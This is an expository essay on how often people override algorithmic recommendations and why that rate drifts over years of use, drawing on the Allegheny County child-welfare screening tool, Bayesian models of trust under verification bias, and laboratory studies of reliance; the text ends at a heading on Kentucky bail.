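# How Human Override Rates of Algorithmic Advice Change over Years of Use

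## What an override rate measures and how it can drift

Many organisations give staff an algorithm's recommendations but leave the final decision to them. Judges see risk scores before they set bail, doctors see warnings as they prescribe, and traders see a model's forecasts. Not following a recommendation is called an override, and the override rate is the share of recommendations overridden in a given period. Managers and researchers watch this rate because it is easy to log and they take it as a sign of how much independent judgment remains. The rate often changes over months and years. A fall can mean that people have learned when the tool is right or that they have stopped checking it, and nobody can tell which from the rate alone.

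A child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a well-documented case. The county's call screeners decide which reports of possible neglect deserve an investigation. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that condenses hundreds of items of county data about a family into a score from 1 to 20. In the first version, when the model scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the screener's display showed "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the county should investigate. Staff could still refuse, but only with a supervisor's approval.

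De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the tool's first seventeen months. Staff investigated 66% of the calls that carried the label, so the override rate was 34%. A software fault had caused some database queries to wrongly return zeros, and the label appeared on some calls whose correct score was too low for it. Staff investigated 57% of those calls, so they overrode mistaken labels more often than labels in general (43% against 34%) but still followed more than half of them.

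Adherence means following the recommendation, so the adherence rate is one minus the override rate, or 66% in this case. Deference means following a recommendation because the algorithm gave it, rather than because one's own assessment agrees. The catch rate is the share of the algorithm's wrong recommendations that people override. At the hotline it was 43%, if "wrong" means "miscalculated". The false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that people override. Drift is a gradual change in the override rate over months or years of use. Exposure is how much one person has used the tool, measured in cases, sessions or time since first use.

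Even the plain override rate differs between sources. *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), from Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS), reports 63% adherence to the "mandatory" label in the first full year. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports 61% for December 2016 to November 2018. A later DHS research summary (2024) cites an early study in which supervisors overrode only about a quarter of the labels. The override rate for one label on one hotline was therefore 25%, 34%, 37% or 39%, depending on the source. These figures are weak evidence of an upward drift, because several of the periods overlap and the rules about which calls to include differ. De-Arteaga and colleagues left out calls about families already under investigation, which probably lowers the rate. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects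 of System Load on Child Welfare Screening* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 64,870 referrals to a county hotline with the same kind of tool and found that the odds of a departure from its advice were more than twice as high when the family already had an open case.

### Three acts that go by one name

People use "override" for acts that have little in common. At the hotline, where a screener has to make a decision about every call, an override means that the screener or supervisor rejects the decision the tool recommends and chooses another.

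Dismissing a warning is a different act. A doctor has already chosen a drug when an alert about a possible allergy appears on the screen, and the doctor overrides the alert by carrying on. Designers set such warnings to catch rare harms, so many of them are irrelevant to the patient in question, and a high override rate can be perfectly sensible. (Clinicians have in fact overridden drug-allergy alerts more and more often over the years.)

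Some systems, such as trading programs and AI agents that carry out whole tasks, act on their own unless a person steps in. Overriding such a system means stopping it, and inaction counts as adherence. An override rate near zero can therefore come from an attentive supervisor who agrees with every step or from one who isn't watching.

The effort an override takes also varies, sometimes within a single tool. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) reports that under the hotline's later rules, staff need a supervisor's explicit approval to close a call with a high-risk notice but not to investigate one with a low-risk notice. In both cases the software now fills in the default answer, and Allegheny County DHS says that supervisors change it "regularly". Override rates from 2017 and 2023 would therefore measure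 somewhat different acts, with the later one a little closer to stopping an automated action.

### Agreement, reliance and weight of advice

Adherence rates include many decisions that staff would have made without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that before the hotline had any tool, screeners investigated 58% of the calls that would later have qualified for the "mandatory" label. After the launch, they investigated 71% of such calls. The researchers saw no change in policy or in the type of calls around that date. If the calls did stay much the same, the tool accounts for about 13 of the 71 percentage points, and an analyst who treated all 71 as reliance on the algorithm would overstate its influence more than fivefold.

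Laboratory researchers get around this by asking people for an answer, showing them the advice, and then letting them revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 used such a sequence. It yields two measures. The agreement fraction, which is the same as adherence, is how often the final answer matches the advice. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice. The two can differ widely. The review *Man and machine* (2026) cites judges who followed a risk tool's bail recommendations 70% of the time, and laboratory participants who changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. The people and tasks differed, so one figure cannot be subtracted from the other, but part of the gap arises because the agreement fraction includes cases where the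 person's first answer already matched the advice.

When a person's first answer is on record, researchers can also sort the cases where person and tool disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses four outcomes. A person who starts out right and gets wrong advice can keep or change their answer, as can a person who starts out wrong and gets correct advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help and that bad advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. These figures are similar to the false override rate and one minus the catch rate, respectively, but not identical, because a catch rate covers every wrong recommendation, including those where the person had no good answer to begin with.

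For numerical estimates, where nobody simply accepts or rejects, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a valuer first estimates a house at $200,000, sees the model's figure of $240,000, and settles on $210,000. The weight of advice is the valuer's $10,000 shift divided by the $40,000 gap between the first estimate and the advice, or 0.25. Zero means the valuer ignored the model, and one means the valuer adopted its figure. The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. A mean of 0.5 is ambiguous because it can come from a group in which everyone moves halfway or from one in which half the members adopt the advice and the other half ignore it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes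 that, of the common reliance measures, only this one extends to answers on a continuous scale.

Written advice needs yet another measure of reliance. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had people draft plans for events and measured reliance by the similarity between the AI's text and the person's. People randomly assigned to receive advice came away more confident in the AI and in themselves. The study covered only a few tasks in one sitting. If such gains accumulate over months, using a tool would itself change how people use it.

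Workplaces rarely record a person's answer before showing them the recommendation. The nearest substitute is to compare decisions made with and without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares a judge's bail rulings in cases with and without a risk recommendation, which adjusts for the disagreement that would have existed anyway. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the overrides were not reliably correct.

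An override rate may also include decisions in which nobody saw the advice. In the field experiment *Better Together?* (2025), child-welfare workers consulted the algorithm in at least 73% of decisions. If a worker never opened the score, it makes little sense to count a match as adherence or deference, or a mismatch as an override. A rate calculated from every recommendation issued will include these cases, so it will change if workers consult the algorithm more or less often over the years.

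Almost all the laboratory work also comes from short sessions. Raees and Papangelis observe that most studies measure reliance one interaction at a time and that its development over time is under-explored. Twenty of their 22 experiments used novices. Such experiments have produced good definitions, but researchers have to study drift in workplaces, where the data are messier.

### Two tendencies and what they predict for long use

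One of the two dominant ideas in the literature on how people respond to algorithmic advice is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. Much of the research on it, as De-Arteaga and colleagues recount, concerns pilots in highly automated cockpits and distinguishes omission errors from commission errors. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem that the system did not flag, and a commission error by acting on a wrong recommendation despite available contrary information.

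Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. The concept comes mostly from research on forecasting, such as experiments in which people predicted MBA students' performance from their admissions data. Ibrahim and colleagues connect algorithm aversion and its opposite to an older distinction in automation research between disuse, relying on a machine too little, and misuse, relying on it too much.

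Automation bias and algorithm aversion each suggest how the override rate might change over time, though neither is a theory of that change. If automation bias dominates, a long run of mostly correct advice gives people less reason to check, so the override and catch rates should both fall. Aversion suggests that the override rate should rise as people see more errors. Someone who sees 20 recommendations a week from a tool that is right 90% of the time will meet about 100 wrong ones in a year, and each one they notice may reduce their trust in the tool.

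A third process, habituation, is the weakening of a response to a signal that people meet often. When the signal is a warning, this is called alert fatigue. Habituation can push the override rate down or up, depending on the kind of override. The rate falls when a tired screener stops thinking about a default answer and leaves it in place, but it rises when a tired doctor clicks past alerts without reading them. A pooled rate for "AI recommendations" across a hospital could therefore stay flat while attention collapsed.

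Whether people trust an algorithm too much or too little probably depends on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias has mostly used diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle find out the truth, while research on aversion has mostly used predictions of what people will do later, where even the best model is often wrong. The hotline's task was predictive. Its staff shifted towards the tool after it arrived but still departed from it in a third of the labelled calls.

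### One rate, two kinds of override

The override rate is a sum of two parts:

override rate = (tool's error share × catch rate) + (tool's correct share × false override rate)

An increase in the first part is good news and an increase in the second is usually bad news, and the total mixes them. For a yes/no decision, where rejecting a wrong answer automatically yields the right one, the share of final decisions that are wrong follows from the same ingredients:

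final errors = (tool's error share × (1 − catch rate)) + (tool's correct share × false override rate)

A hypothetical tool is right 90% of the time, so of 1,000 recommendations, 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. In year 1, people catch 60% of the errors and overturn 10% of the correct advice, so they override 60 wrong recommendations and 90 correct ones, for an override rate of 15%. The final decision is wrong in 130 cases, which are the 40 errors people missed and the 90 correct recommendations they overrode.

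By year 5 the override rate has dropped to 8.7%. At least two histories fit that number.

| | Year 1 | Year 5, if people became more selective | Year 5, if people checked less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% | 15% |
| False override rate | 10% | 3% | 8% |
| Override rate | 15% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 40% | 69% | 17% |
| Final decisions wrong | 13% | 6.7% | 15.7% |

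In the selective history, people kept catching six errors in ten and mostly stopped overturning good advice, so final errors fell by about half. In the other, they missed 85 of the 100 errors and kept overturning 72 correct answers, so final errors rose. The override rate was the same throughout both histories, so someone tracking only that rate could not tell them apart.

The final error rate can vary more widely than in these two histories. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and people override it 8.7% of the time, the final error rate can be anywhere from 1.3%, if every override corrects a mistake, to 18.7%, if every override creates one.

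In the example, the tool alone would have been wrong 10% of the time. In year 1, its users caught most of its errors but overrode enough correct answers to raise the error rate to 13%. Overrides improve on the tool only when they fix more errors than they introduce. For a tool that is right 90% of the time, the catch rate must be more than nine times the false override rate. It was six times as high in year 1, twenty times as high in the selective version of year 5, and not quite twice as high in the careless version. The more accurate the tool, the higher this ratio must be. At 99% accuracy, it must exceed 99.

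The arithmetic weights both kinds of mistake equally, though they are seldom equally serious. Closing a hotline call about a child in danger is much worse than sending an investigator unnecessarily, so a supervisor might reasonably accept many false overrides in one direction to avoid a few missed errors in the other. The arithmetic also changes when there are more than two options, because a person can spot a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.

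A harder problem is that most organisations cannot fill in the table, because nobody knows which recommendations were wrong. Often the organisation's decision determines whether it learns the outcome. A lender who refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. This creates verification bias, in which an organisation learns about an adviser only from the cases whose outcomes its own decisions reveal. The hotline's software fault was valuable because it let researchers later identify a set of miscalculated recommendations. It served as an accidental version of a seeded error, which is a wrong recommendation that an organisation inserts on purpose to test whether people catch it.

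The hotline's 43% catch rate covers only scores that the fault had miscalculated. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that access to the same records in their original form helped staff detect the miscalculations. The catch rate may well be lower for errors built into the model itself, where the records don't contradict the score.

### How the rate moves when nobody changes

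Suppose a hospital's software issues two types of alert, and every year doctors override 90% of the first type and 50% of the second. When the two types are equally common, the overall override rate is 70%. If the first type grows to 80% of all alerts, the overall rate becomes 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%. Doctors still override each type at the same rate, but the overall rate has risen by 12 percentage points because of a change in the case mix, meaning the proportions of different kinds of cases or alerts in the total.

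An organisation that has kept records by type can easily correct for this by computing a separate rate for each type in each year and combining the rates with fixed weights, such as the first year's volumes. In this example the adjusted rate is 70% in both years. This method corrects only for recorded differences, and cases often change in ways no category captures. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) found that the mix of children referred to the hotline differed between the years before and after the tool was introduced, so the two periods could be compared only after adjusting for age, race, risk score and several other characteristics.

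The override rate can also drift because the tool changes. Allegheny County replaced its original model in November 2018, updated the replacement in January 2019 when the available data changed, and was using a third version from July 2019. Suppose an update cuts the error rate of the imaginary tool above from 10% to 5%, and people still override 60% of wrong advice and 10% of correct advice. The override rate falls from 15% to 12.5%. A manager might read the drop as growing trust, but it happened only because there were fewer errors to catch.

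The score thresholds that determine what counts as an override also change. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that the hotline had no low-risk notice before 2018. From November 2018 the notice covered calls with a score below 10 in which every child was over 11. In October 2019 the county widened it to scores of 12 or less with no child aged 6 or younger. Each change altered the set of calls on which an override was possible, because a score in the middle of the range comes with no recommended answer. Tang and colleagues likewise count a departure only when staff close a call with a high score or investigate one with a low score. A wider low-risk band adds calls with scores nearer the middle, where staff have more grounds to disagree and may never have paid the score much attention. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and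 colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones.

A new threshold can also change how people respond to the tool. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) sets out models in which people respond less to an algorithm as its share of positive flags rises, and also as its error rate rises. One reason is limited capacity. A team that can carry out 50 investigations a week will override more flags when the tool produces 80 than when it produces 55, whatever the team thinks of the tool. Capacity seems to have been a limit at the hotline too. Its overall investigation rate stayed at around 45% before and after the tool arrived, which De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the agency investigating as many cases as its resources allow.

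Workload also affects the override rate, even when the thresholds stay the same. Tang and colleagues found that staff departed from the tool's advice more often when workload was high or low than when it was moderate. They investigated more low-risk calls in quiet periods and closed more high-risk calls in busy ones. The model didn't account for workload, so these overrides may have been sensible. But an agency that grew busier over five years could see its override rate rise even if nobody's opinion of the algorithm had changed.

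Staff turnover can also change the override rate, because new staff have often never done the job without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the screeners in their study who were not misled by miscalculated scores had learned to read the raw records before any score existed, and that later recruits might not do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examines whether the relationship between workers' decisions and the scores differs with experience. If it does, turnover alone will shift the rate for the whole office.

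When use of the tool is optional, the override rate can fall because sceptics stop using it. For example, if 100 users have equal caseloads, and 20 of them override 80% of the recommendations they see while the other 80 override 20%, the overall rate is 32%. If the 20 sceptics stop opening the tool, the rate drops to 20%. A fifth of the workforce has then rejected the tool completely, but the lower rate looks like growing acceptance.

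### Separating drift in people from everything else

Researchers have a few standard remedies, and each one deals with some of these problems and leaves others in place.

The simplest way to remove the effect of staff turnover is to follow the same people over time. Rittenhouse and colleagues identified 29 hotline screeners who had each handled at least 20 calls both before and after the tool was introduced, and compared each screener's decisions across the two periods. They were studying racial gaps, but the method suits overrides equally well. However, it limits the sample to people who stayed in the job, who may be those who work best with its tools.

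To deal with changing models, the same researchers used a single version of the tool to rescore earlier referrals, going back to January 2013. A "high-risk" call then means the same thing in every year, which solves much of the case-mix problem. This only partly solves the problem for overrides, because a screener in 2017 reacted to the score displayed that day, and the recalculated score can fall on the other side of the threshold. An analyst of drift needs the recalculated score to compare similar referrals across years and the displayed score to know what the screener rejected.

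A comparison group helps separate a tool's effect from changes that affect the whole organisation. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report of outright abuse, so the hotline's tool plays no part in those decisions. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) compares these abuse reports with the neglect reports where staff did use the tool. The probability that an investigation led to an open case fell by 20% among the neglect reports and by 18.4% among the abuse reports. Without the second figure, one might have credited the tool with a change that was happening anyway. The later period also included the first year of COVID-19, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince say they cannot fully separate the tool's effect from the effects of policy changes and the pandemic.

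The most general remedy is a regression with person fixed effects. In words, the model is:

chance of an override = person effect + calendar effect + effect of exposure + characteristics of the case

The person effect is a separate constant for each individual. It absorbs that person's stable tendency to override, so the estimated effect of exposure comes only from changes within the same person, and turnover, including the departure of sceptics, cannot create an apparent trend by itself. The calendar effect is a separate constant for each month or year. It absorbs software updates, new policies and pandemics, provided they affect everyone at once. Tang and colleagues use a model of this kind, with screener effects, time controls and details of each referral, to study workload rather than exposure.

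Separating exposure from calendar time is the difficult part. If everyone starts on the same day, as the hotline's original screeners did in August 2016, then everyone reaches twelve months of exposure in August 2017, and no statistical method can separate learning from whatever else happened that year. Staggered start dates only partly solve this problem. A person's months of exposure always equal the current month minus the month that person started. A regression with a constant for every person and every month already accounts for both, so it cannot separately estimate a steady straight-line effect of exposure. It can estimate only bends in the curve, such as a quick change in the first few weeks followed by a plateau.

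This problem has two reasonable solutions. One is to measure exposure in cases instead of months, because people work through cases at different speeds and so their exposure doesn't rise by the same amount each month. The other is to drop the person effects and compare newcomers with veterans in the same month, using the same version of the tool on similar cases. That comparison can detect a steady effect of exposure, but it assumes that people hired in different years would otherwise have behaved alike.

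## How people learn whether to trust an algorithm

As people use a tool, they see how its advice turns out, and this alone might change how often they override it. Knowing how fast a perfect reasoner would learn from these outcomes helps to judge whether such learning could explain drift that goes on for years.

### An ideal learner

Suppose a new tool is right either 90% or 70% of the time, and its user thinks the two equally likely. After each recommendation the user finds out whether it was correct. Bayes' rule then gives the belief the user ought to hold:

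new odds that it is the 90% tool = old odds × (chance of this result from a 90% tool ÷ chance of this result from a 70% tool)

Suppose a user thinks a tool is equally likely to be one that is right 90% of the time or one that is right 70% of the time. A correct recommendation multiplies the odds that it is the better tool by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29, which raises the user's belief from 50% to 56%. An error multiplies the odds by 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or one third, which lowers the belief from 50% to 25%. It therefore takes about four correct recommendations to offset one error, even if the user has no dislike of machines. Both tools are usually right, so a correct recommendation is weak evidence about which one the user has. An error is stronger evidence because the worse tool errs three times as often.

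The order of the results does not affect the ideal learner's final belief, but it strongly affects what the learner believes along the way. An error on the first recommendation lowers the learner's belief that the tool is the 90% one by 25 points, while the same error after twenty correct results lowers it by about one point. Early errors are common even with a good tool. A 90% tool has a 41% chance of making at least one mistake in its first five recommendations, and anyone who sees a mistake among those five will rationally finish them thinking the tool is more likely the 70% one. A user who stops opening the tool at that point gets no later evidence to correct the impression.

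A user who keeps using the tool learns quickly. With the 90% tool, the log-odds rise by 0.116 per recommendation on average, so belief reaches 95% after about 25 recommendations, which is early in the second week for someone who sees 20 a week. Telling a 90% tool from an 88% one with the same confidence takes about 1,500 recommendations, or nearly a year and a half at that pace, but a difference of two points would rarely change anyone's decision.

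If people get complete feedback on an algorithm's accuracy, their override rate should change quickly in the first weeks and little afterwards. If the rate keeps changing for years while the tool and the cases stay the same, people are probably either reacting to something other than accuracy or not seeing the outcomes.

### When the decision hides the outcome

Bayes' rule can only work on results that the user sees, so verification bias can distort what the user learns. To find out how much damage it does, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, built a mathematical model of a person who supervises a machine over a long run of similar decisions. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* uses the example of a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy. Each patient goes through the same steps:

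1. The doctor examines the patient and forms her own judgment, cancer or no cancer.
2. The machine recommends a biopsy or advises against one. The doctor doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is, but she holds some belief about it, expressed as the probability that it is better.
3. She combines her judgment, the machine's advice and that belief into a probability of cancer, and performs the biopsy if the probability reaches a fixed threshold.
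4. If she performs the biopsy, she learns the truth and updates her belief about the machine by Bayes' rule. If she doesn't, she learns nothing and her belief stays where it was.

Because the stakes are high, the doctor always does what seems best for the patient in front of her and never orders a biopsy just to test the algorithm. If she were certain whether her judgment or the algorithm's was better, she would follow the better one whenever they disagreed.

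Her belief therefore determines what evidence she gets. While she trusts the machine, she performs biopsies only when it recommends them, so she learns whether those recommendations were right but never whether its all-clears were. While she distrusts it, she performs biopsies on the patients she herself suspects, and can compare the results with the machine's advice whether or not it recommended a biopsy. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that evidence gathered while she distrusts the machine always pushes her belief towards the truth on average, whereas evidence gathered while she trusts it can push her belief the wrong way.

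An example with invented numbers shows how. The better machine flags 90% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy patients, while the worse one flags and clears 70%. The doctor is right 80% of the time, one patient in five has cancer, and she performs a biopsy when the chance of cancer is at least 20%. She therefore follows the machine whenever she thinks it is probably the better one. In this example it is the better one, and she follows it for 1,000 patients.

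| Patients | Does she learn the outcome? | Effect on her log-odds that the machine is better |
|---|---|---|
| 180 with cancer, flagged | Yes | +45 |
| 80 healthy, flagged | Yes | −88 |
| 720 healthy, cleared | No | +181, if she knew |
| 20 with cancer, cleared | No | −22, if she knew |

Seeing all 1,000 results would add 116 to her log-odds and leave her in no doubt, but the 260 she does see subtract 43. Most of the machine's value comes from sparing 720 healthy patients a biopsy, and she never counts those cases in its favor.

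In practice she would stop following the machine long before the thousandth patient. Once her belief drops below 50%, she returns to her own judgment and performs biopsies on patients she suspects. The machine's advice turns out to be right for nine in ten of these patients, so her belief climbs until she follows the machine again, then starts to sink, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. In the long run she follows the machine for about 47% of her patients and overrides it for about 14% of all patients. Her decisions are right about 85% of the time, compared with 90% if she always followed the machine. A large department of such doctors would show a steady override rate of around 14% year after year, which a manager could easily mistake for settled professional judgment even though each doctor keeps switching between the machine's advice and her own judgment.

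Whether this happens depends on the base rate, meaning the share of cases in which acting is the right choice. While a user follows the machine, the average change in log-odds per case in this example is

base rate × machine's hit rate × 0.25 − (1 − base rate) × machine's false-alarm rate × 1.10

This is zero at a base rate of 33% for the better machine, which has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and at 65% for the worse machine, which has rates of 70% and 30%. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that two such cut-offs exist in general and determine the long-run outcome for the user.

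| Base rate | If the machine is better than the user | If the machine is worse than the user |
|---|---|---|
| 33% or less | The user wavers forever | The user learns to ignore it |
| Between 33% and 65% | The user learns to follow it | The user learns to ignore it |
| Above 65% | The user learns to follow it | The user may end up following it for good |

The bottom right-hand result is the more worrying of the two failures. Suppose 80% of loan applicants would repay, and a loan officer who is right 80% of the time has a scoring tool that is right only 70% of the time. Out of 1,000 applicants, the tool recommends lending to 560 who would repay and 60 who would default. An officer who follows it sees 90% of the loans repaid and grows more confident in the tool. The tool also turns away 240 applicants who would have repaid. Knowing this would change the officer's mind, but nobody finds out.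 An officer who starts out distrustful lends on personal judgment, sees that the tool was wrong about many of those loans, and correctly learns to ignore it. Two equally careful officers with the same tool can therefore settle permanently at opposite extremes because of different first impressions or early luck.

### Mistrust and the cases nobody checks

People usually attribute persistent overriding to algorithm aversion. According to *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, the setting in which people decide can also produce this behaviour in someone with no prejudice against machines, such as the doctor in the example, who overrides a better machine forever.

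The model also includes two kinds of aversion. A user might give extra weight to personal judgment when making a decision. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that, within limits, this changes the point at which the user starts to override but not the long-run outcomes in the table. Or a user might count each of the machine's errors for more than Bayes' rule allows, which does change those outcomes. In the biopsy example, a doctor who gives errors more than about twice their proper weight ends up permanently rejecting the better machine. The same habit would help the loan officer, who at a little over twice the proper weight is certain to reject the inferior tool in the end, whatever the officer's starting belief. Users don't know whether they have a good adviser or a bad one, so they can't tell whether overreacting to errors will help or hurt them.

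The model's weakest assumption is probably that people learn nothing from the cases they don't verify. In the biopsy example, doctor and machine would agree that there is no cancer in 58% of patients if the machine were the better one and in 46% if it were the worse one, so the doctor could learn something just by counting agreements. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a user who makes full use of unverified cases always learns the truth. With the biopsy numbers, the doctor would escape the endless cycle if she gave these cases about a third of the weight they deserve. The model contains no data on how much weight real professionals give them.

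In practice, the evidence a doctor sees can also be less favorable to the machine than the model assumes. A cancer that the machine missed may well be discovered later, when the patient returns with symptoms, but no later event confirms a correct all-clear. If the doctor learned of the 20 missed cancers in the table but not the 720 correct all-clears, her evidence would go from −43 to −65, and she would lose trust in the better machine even sooner.

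### How people update when they see every outcome

Most experiments remove verification bias by telling people the right answer whatever they decide. This makes them a good test of how people use evidence once they have it.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 240 American adults made 7,200 decisions. Each person did ten rounds of each of three tasks with the same simulated AI assistant: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures, and shuffled the order of the tasks. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw both the correct answer and the AI's, and estimated the chance that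 the AI would get the next one right.

How far a person should move after one result depends on how firmly they held their starting belief. To measure this, the researchers asked everyone in advance what they would think after one correct answer and after one wrong one. From the replies, they worked out how many imaginary past observations each person's belief was worth. Someone who starts at 70%, with a belief worth ten observations, should drop by 0.70 ÷ 11, or about 6.4 percentage points, after one wrong answer. On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The estimated ratio of actual to expected movement was 0.52, or between 0.47 and 0.49 under other ways of handling unusable replies. At a ratio of 0.52, the person in the example would drop by about 3.3 points.

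This may be compatible with algorithm aversion, though the two seem to conflict, because the ratio of 0.52 pools reactions to errors with reactions to correct answers. People could update too little overall and still react more strongly to errors than to successes. Updating this slowly doesn't explain drift over years, however. If the ideal learner took only half of each step on the logarithmic scale, reaching 95% confidence in the 90% tool would take about 50 recommendations instead of 25, which is a matter of weeks.

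People did, however, carry their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Participants who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next, although the AI's accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. That seems too strict, since a system's performance on one task is usually some evidence of its performance on another. Even so, participants carried over their impression of the AI, and the accuracy they had witnessed made no further difference once the researchers accounted for that impression. If the same thing happens when an organisation replaces its model with a better or worse one, the old model's reputation will distort override rates for a while afterwards.

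In an analysis of the Delft data that included both belief in the AI and confidence in oneself, ten more points of belief raised the odds of handing over the decision by about 21%, while ten more points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. A person's override rate can therefore change because they have become more or less confident in their own ability, even if their opinion of the tool has not changed. However, participants made this choice before seeing the AI's answer, which is somewhat different from rejecting advice they had already read.

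### First impressions and recovery

*Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a research summary from Indiana University, reports that users lose more trust over errors early in a session than over later ones, which they generally forgive. The ideal learner shows the same pattern, and some of it is rational, because a first error should change a belief far more than a twenty-first. The proper test for bias is whether two people who have seen the same number of errors in a different order still disagree at the end, since two rational people would agree.

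Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, followed 201 people over three sessions in one week. Participants searched twelve houses for the only one that met a fictional client's requirements, and earned a bonus for finding it. They could ask an intelligent system for a suggestion. Some groups got accurate suggestions throughout, while others got bad ones in some or all sessions. First impressions strongly affected trust, which changed slowly over the sessions. But people who got bad suggestions in the first session regained trust, and could come to trust the system considerably more, when later sessions were accurate. Trust was easier to regain here than it would be in many jobs, because participants could check the suggested house against the requirements before submitting it.

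Trust can also last over a long series of cases. In Kahr and colleagues' *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. The researchers randomly varied whether the model was accurate and whether its explanations sounded human. People trusted the accurate model more. Their reliance on the advice did not decline over the 20 cases, and their reported trust in the accurate model rose. Human-sounding explanations increased trust only when the model was accurate. Reported trust and reliance thus changed differently in the same people, so staff surveys may be a poor substitute for data on overrides.

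### When people start to think like the tool

*When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments that most closely resemble repeated use of an algorithm at work. In six studies of three sessions each, people rated the creditworthiness of companies with help from an AI that was more accurate than they were. Over time, their first estimates, made before they saw the advice, became more similar to the AI's.

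The conference paper *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with business students in South Korea, 122 in one and 135 in the other. Each student rated 30 anonymised companies on a 20-point scale over about two months. For each company, they made an estimate, saw the AI's rating, and said whether they wanted to change their own. They chose to change it in about a third of the 7,710 ratings. They agreed to revise more often when the AI's rating was further from their own, but they then moved a smaller share of the distance towards it.

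The second experiment added the company's credit score from the previous year, which participants saw before making their first estimate. Without that score, the gap between first estimates and AI advice shrank by about 0.04 points with each company rated. With it, the gap grew by about 0.08 points per company. These figures describe change only within a session, because the analysis accounts separately for jumps between sessions. Still, they suggest that people move towards an AI's advice less readily when they have another source of information, as office workers normally do. *The Confidence Equation*, the Journal of Management Studies' later summary of all six studies, reports that accuracy and reliance on the AI both rose from session to session, that participants never deferred to the AI completely, and that full-time employees behaved broadly like the students.

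As people's first estimates converge on the AI's, they have less to override, so the override rate will fall even if they give the advice no more weight than before. This convergence could be healthy, since the AI was better at rating companies and anyone who improved at the task would have moved towards its estimates anyway. But people may instead have learned to predict what the AI would recommend, including its mistakes. Researchers can distinguish the two only by looking at cases where the AI is wrong, because only people who have learned the task should still disagree with it there.

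### From sessions to years

Participants made 30 decisions over two months in the credit-rating studies and 30 in the Delft study. The legal task had 20 cases, and the housing study had two searches in each of three sessions. Someone who sees 20 recommendations a week passes all of these totals within two weeks. These studies can therefore show how people form and revise a first opinion of a tool, but not how they behave after the thousandth recommendation, when they have long since stopped wondering how accurate it is. The Delft result on half-sized steps is probably a fair guide to the early period. Boredom, fading skills and fear of blame have little time to develop in studies this short, and the participants had only a small bonus at stake.

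An even bigger difference is how much feedback people get on outcomes. The Delft participants saw the right answer after every round, while the credit raters in the 2022 experiments saw only their overall performance at the end of each session, so they could not tell which advice had been good. Workplaces vary far more, from markets, where prices soon show whether a forecast was right, to courts, where the outcome may arrive months later or never. De Véricourt and Gurkan's model suggests that this variation should have a large effect on where override rates settle. The Delft, legal and housing experiments varied the AI's accuracy but not the feedback, so the model's central prediction still needs a test in which some people see every outcome and others see only those their own decisions reveal.

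## Judges, officials and the fading influence of risk scores

Judges get little feedback on the risk scores they use. A defendant's new crime may come to light years after the decision, and a defendant in jail has little chance to commit one. Judges who went by outcomes alone would therefore take a long time to change their minds about a tool. Yet in Kentucky and Virginia, judges seem to have overridden their state's tool more often within a few years of its launch, and in one Texas county the effect of a new tool disappeared within two months.

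### Kentucky's bail recommendations

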